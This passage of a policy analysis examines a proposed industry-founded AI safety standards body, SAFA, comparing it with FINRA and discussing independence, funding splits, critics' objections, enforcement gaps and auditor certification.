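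The candidates for scientific adviser are Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano. Both have the technical knowledge to notice a weak test. Independent experts are hard to find in so small a field, and Christiano's other roles are an example of the problem. 李 describes him as both an adviser to CAISI and a board member of OpenAI's foundation. He might help SAFA and CAISI coordinate, but he would have to stay out of decisions about OpenAI's models, and those decisions would be a large part of the job.

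### Who should write, build and test

Vinh Nguyen used to be the NSA's chief AI officer, Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, and Kat Duffy works on digital policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published on the Council's site in July 2026, they thought that a body modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC could be reasonable, and they listed five questions that its designers had not resolved.

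The first was independence. They compared the plan to credit ratings, where the company selling a bond pays the agency that grades it. Ratings agencies gave high grades to many mortgage investments that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. A public majority on the board helps, but Nguyen and colleagues warned of "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire interests of their own.

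A test of a frontier model might produce information that is itself a national security asset, which no FINRA inspection has ever done. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. If intelligence agencies controlled it too closely, it would become one of their branches without the legal protections that apply to them. If they kept away, some dangerous capabilities might go unexamined.

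They asked whether the body would have legitimacy with foreign governments, which may not trust an organization that American companies fund, and with ordinary people, who may care more about jobs and privacy than about pathogens. They also pointed out that evaluators currently get access to a model only when its developer agrees, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. The measurements are also immature, and a certificate can go out of date as soon as the developer changes the model.

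To deal with the conflict of interest, Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work into three jobs.

| Job | Who does it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested" | A separate body, not yet named | Only neutral sources, with no money from AI companies |
| Building and maintaining shared test tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons | AI companies |
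| Evaluating models | Institutions that serve the public interest, such as RAND working with the Center for Democracy & Technology | Not spelled out, though companies would make funding commitments tied to model access |

The division makes financial sense because writing a specification takes a small expert staff, while testing takes a great deal of computing power. Twelve specialists at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $6 million a year, which a foundation or a government could afford. The developers could then pay for testing, which costs more, without paying the people who decide what counts as dangerous.

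Keeping the jobs apart would be harder in practice. Suppose the specification allows a model 100 million tokens for a network attack, but the industry-funded testing software becomes unreliable after 10 million. Either the evaluators test with too small a budget, or the specification writers wait for the toolmakers, who could delay the standard without voting on it. The specification writers would need enough money of their own to have the software fixed. Evaluators would also still depend partly on the companies they judged, so the problem with credit ratings would remain.

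The other recommendations deal with some of these weaknesses. Companies would commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that none could quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Findings would come in three tiers: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details. A small, cleared group of intelligence staff could help improve the tests but not write them. Allied governments and public interest groups would have reserved seats.

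Nguyen and colleagues also want early certificates to cover a developer's processes and monitoring rather than a model's score on one day. That is sensible for judging whether a company is careful. But where a safeguard depends on a threshold, a score is still needed to decide whether a given version of the model has reached it. A score reported with its date and margin of error would be better than no score.

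SAFA, as its planners have described it, would conflict with the central part of this design, because the three companies would set up the body that writes the standards, certifies the auditors and perhaps runs the tests. Nguyen and colleagues criticized the plan when it still included federal oversight, and their criticism applies more strongly without it.

### Objections from outside the group

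Meta objects to coordination itself. Fladgate reported Zuckerberg's argument that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. Meta thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. The argument has some merit, since a company whose model wipes its customers' files will lose customers. It is much weaker for dual-use capabilities, where the people harmed may have no connection to the developer. Similarly, members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme appeared to reduce accidents at their own plants but not the pollution that mostly harmed others.

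In September Huang said that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science" and that making them was irresponsible. Nvidia sells chips to most of these companies and would lose sales in a slowdown, but that doesn't make him wrong. His doubts are a better argument against a slowdown than against common tests, because good tests would provide evidence for his view if the risks are as small as he thinks.

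Smaller and open developers worry about who controls the rules. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel", but he accepts that AI needs guardrails. He wrote in a blog post, quoted by The Straits Times, that the dispute is about who drafts the rules, who has a say in them and who benefits. Axios made a related point about cost, that a start-up would have to hire the lawyers and security teams needed for a complicated certification, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ them.

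The proposal in Hassabis's essay partly addresses this. Models below the frontier would be exempt, so most start-ups and universities would not have to do anything. Any organisation could become a frontier developer by building a model that met the benchmarks, and he thought the title would be prestigious. Open-source representatives would sit on the board.

The planners' decision to leave most open models out of the first round would also spare the developers of those models the expense. But it doesn't resolve Gomez's complaint about participation, and may make the problem worse, because a developer that SAFA doesn't test in 2027 may have no say in the standard that SAFA applies to it in 2028. The developers could easily fix this by giving outsiders seats before their models qualify. Hassabis promised something similar in his essay, but the reports on SAFA don't mention it.

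李 relays a simpler criticism from a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another institution. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Forum. SAFA would add little if it were a second board of company representatives, but it would be worth having if it could do things the Forum can't, such as certifying auditors or judging a member's results even when the member objects.

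### What SAFA would lack

The table sets the main parts of FINRA's design beside the plans for AI.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Voluntary reviews, later a condition of US deployment | Undecided, with three founding companies |
| Money | Fees from more than 3,000 firms | Mostly from industry | Not disclosed |
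| Board | More public than industry governors | Independent majority | Not disclosed |
| Approval of rules | SEC | Federal oversight, with no agency named | No government oversight |
| Punishment | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Loss of access to the US market, once reviews become compulsory | Not set out |
| Outside appeal | SEC, then the courts | Not described | Not described |

The founders could supply some of these parts themselves. They could give independent members a majority on the board, publish draft standards for comment and let a panel of retired judges hear appeals. They could also sign contracts, enforceable in court, that let SAFA fine them or publish their failed test results.

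A contract can't bind a company that doesn't sign it. When NASD membership was voluntary, NASD could make non-members pay more for shares because Congress had expressly allowed it. If SAFA's members agreed to charge non-members more for cloud computing, they would risk an antitrust suit. FINRA's rules also have considerable protection from antitrust law because the SEC supervises them. SAFA would have no such protection, so it would have to be more cautious than FINRA on the matters where it needed to be firm.

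The number of members matters too. FINRA can expel a broker and keep operating because its budget doesn't depend on any single one. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paid equal shares, each would provide a third of SAFA's money, along with a large part of what it was set up to test. A company that disliked a result could seriously damage SAFA by leaving. The long commitments that Nguyen and colleagues recommend would help, especially if each founder paid several years' contributions into a fund and couldn't withdraw them.

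SAFA might get some outside authority through the auditors it certifies. Companies that signed the September accord with the White House are due to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. That is probably too early for SAFA to have certified any. Tam's *United States* explains that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and that several bills in Congress would also require audits, though none had become law by late November. If a state accepted only auditors SAFA had certified, developers that had never joined SAFA would have to deal with its standards. The state would then have good reason to demand a public majority on SAFA's board and a right of appeal to state officials.
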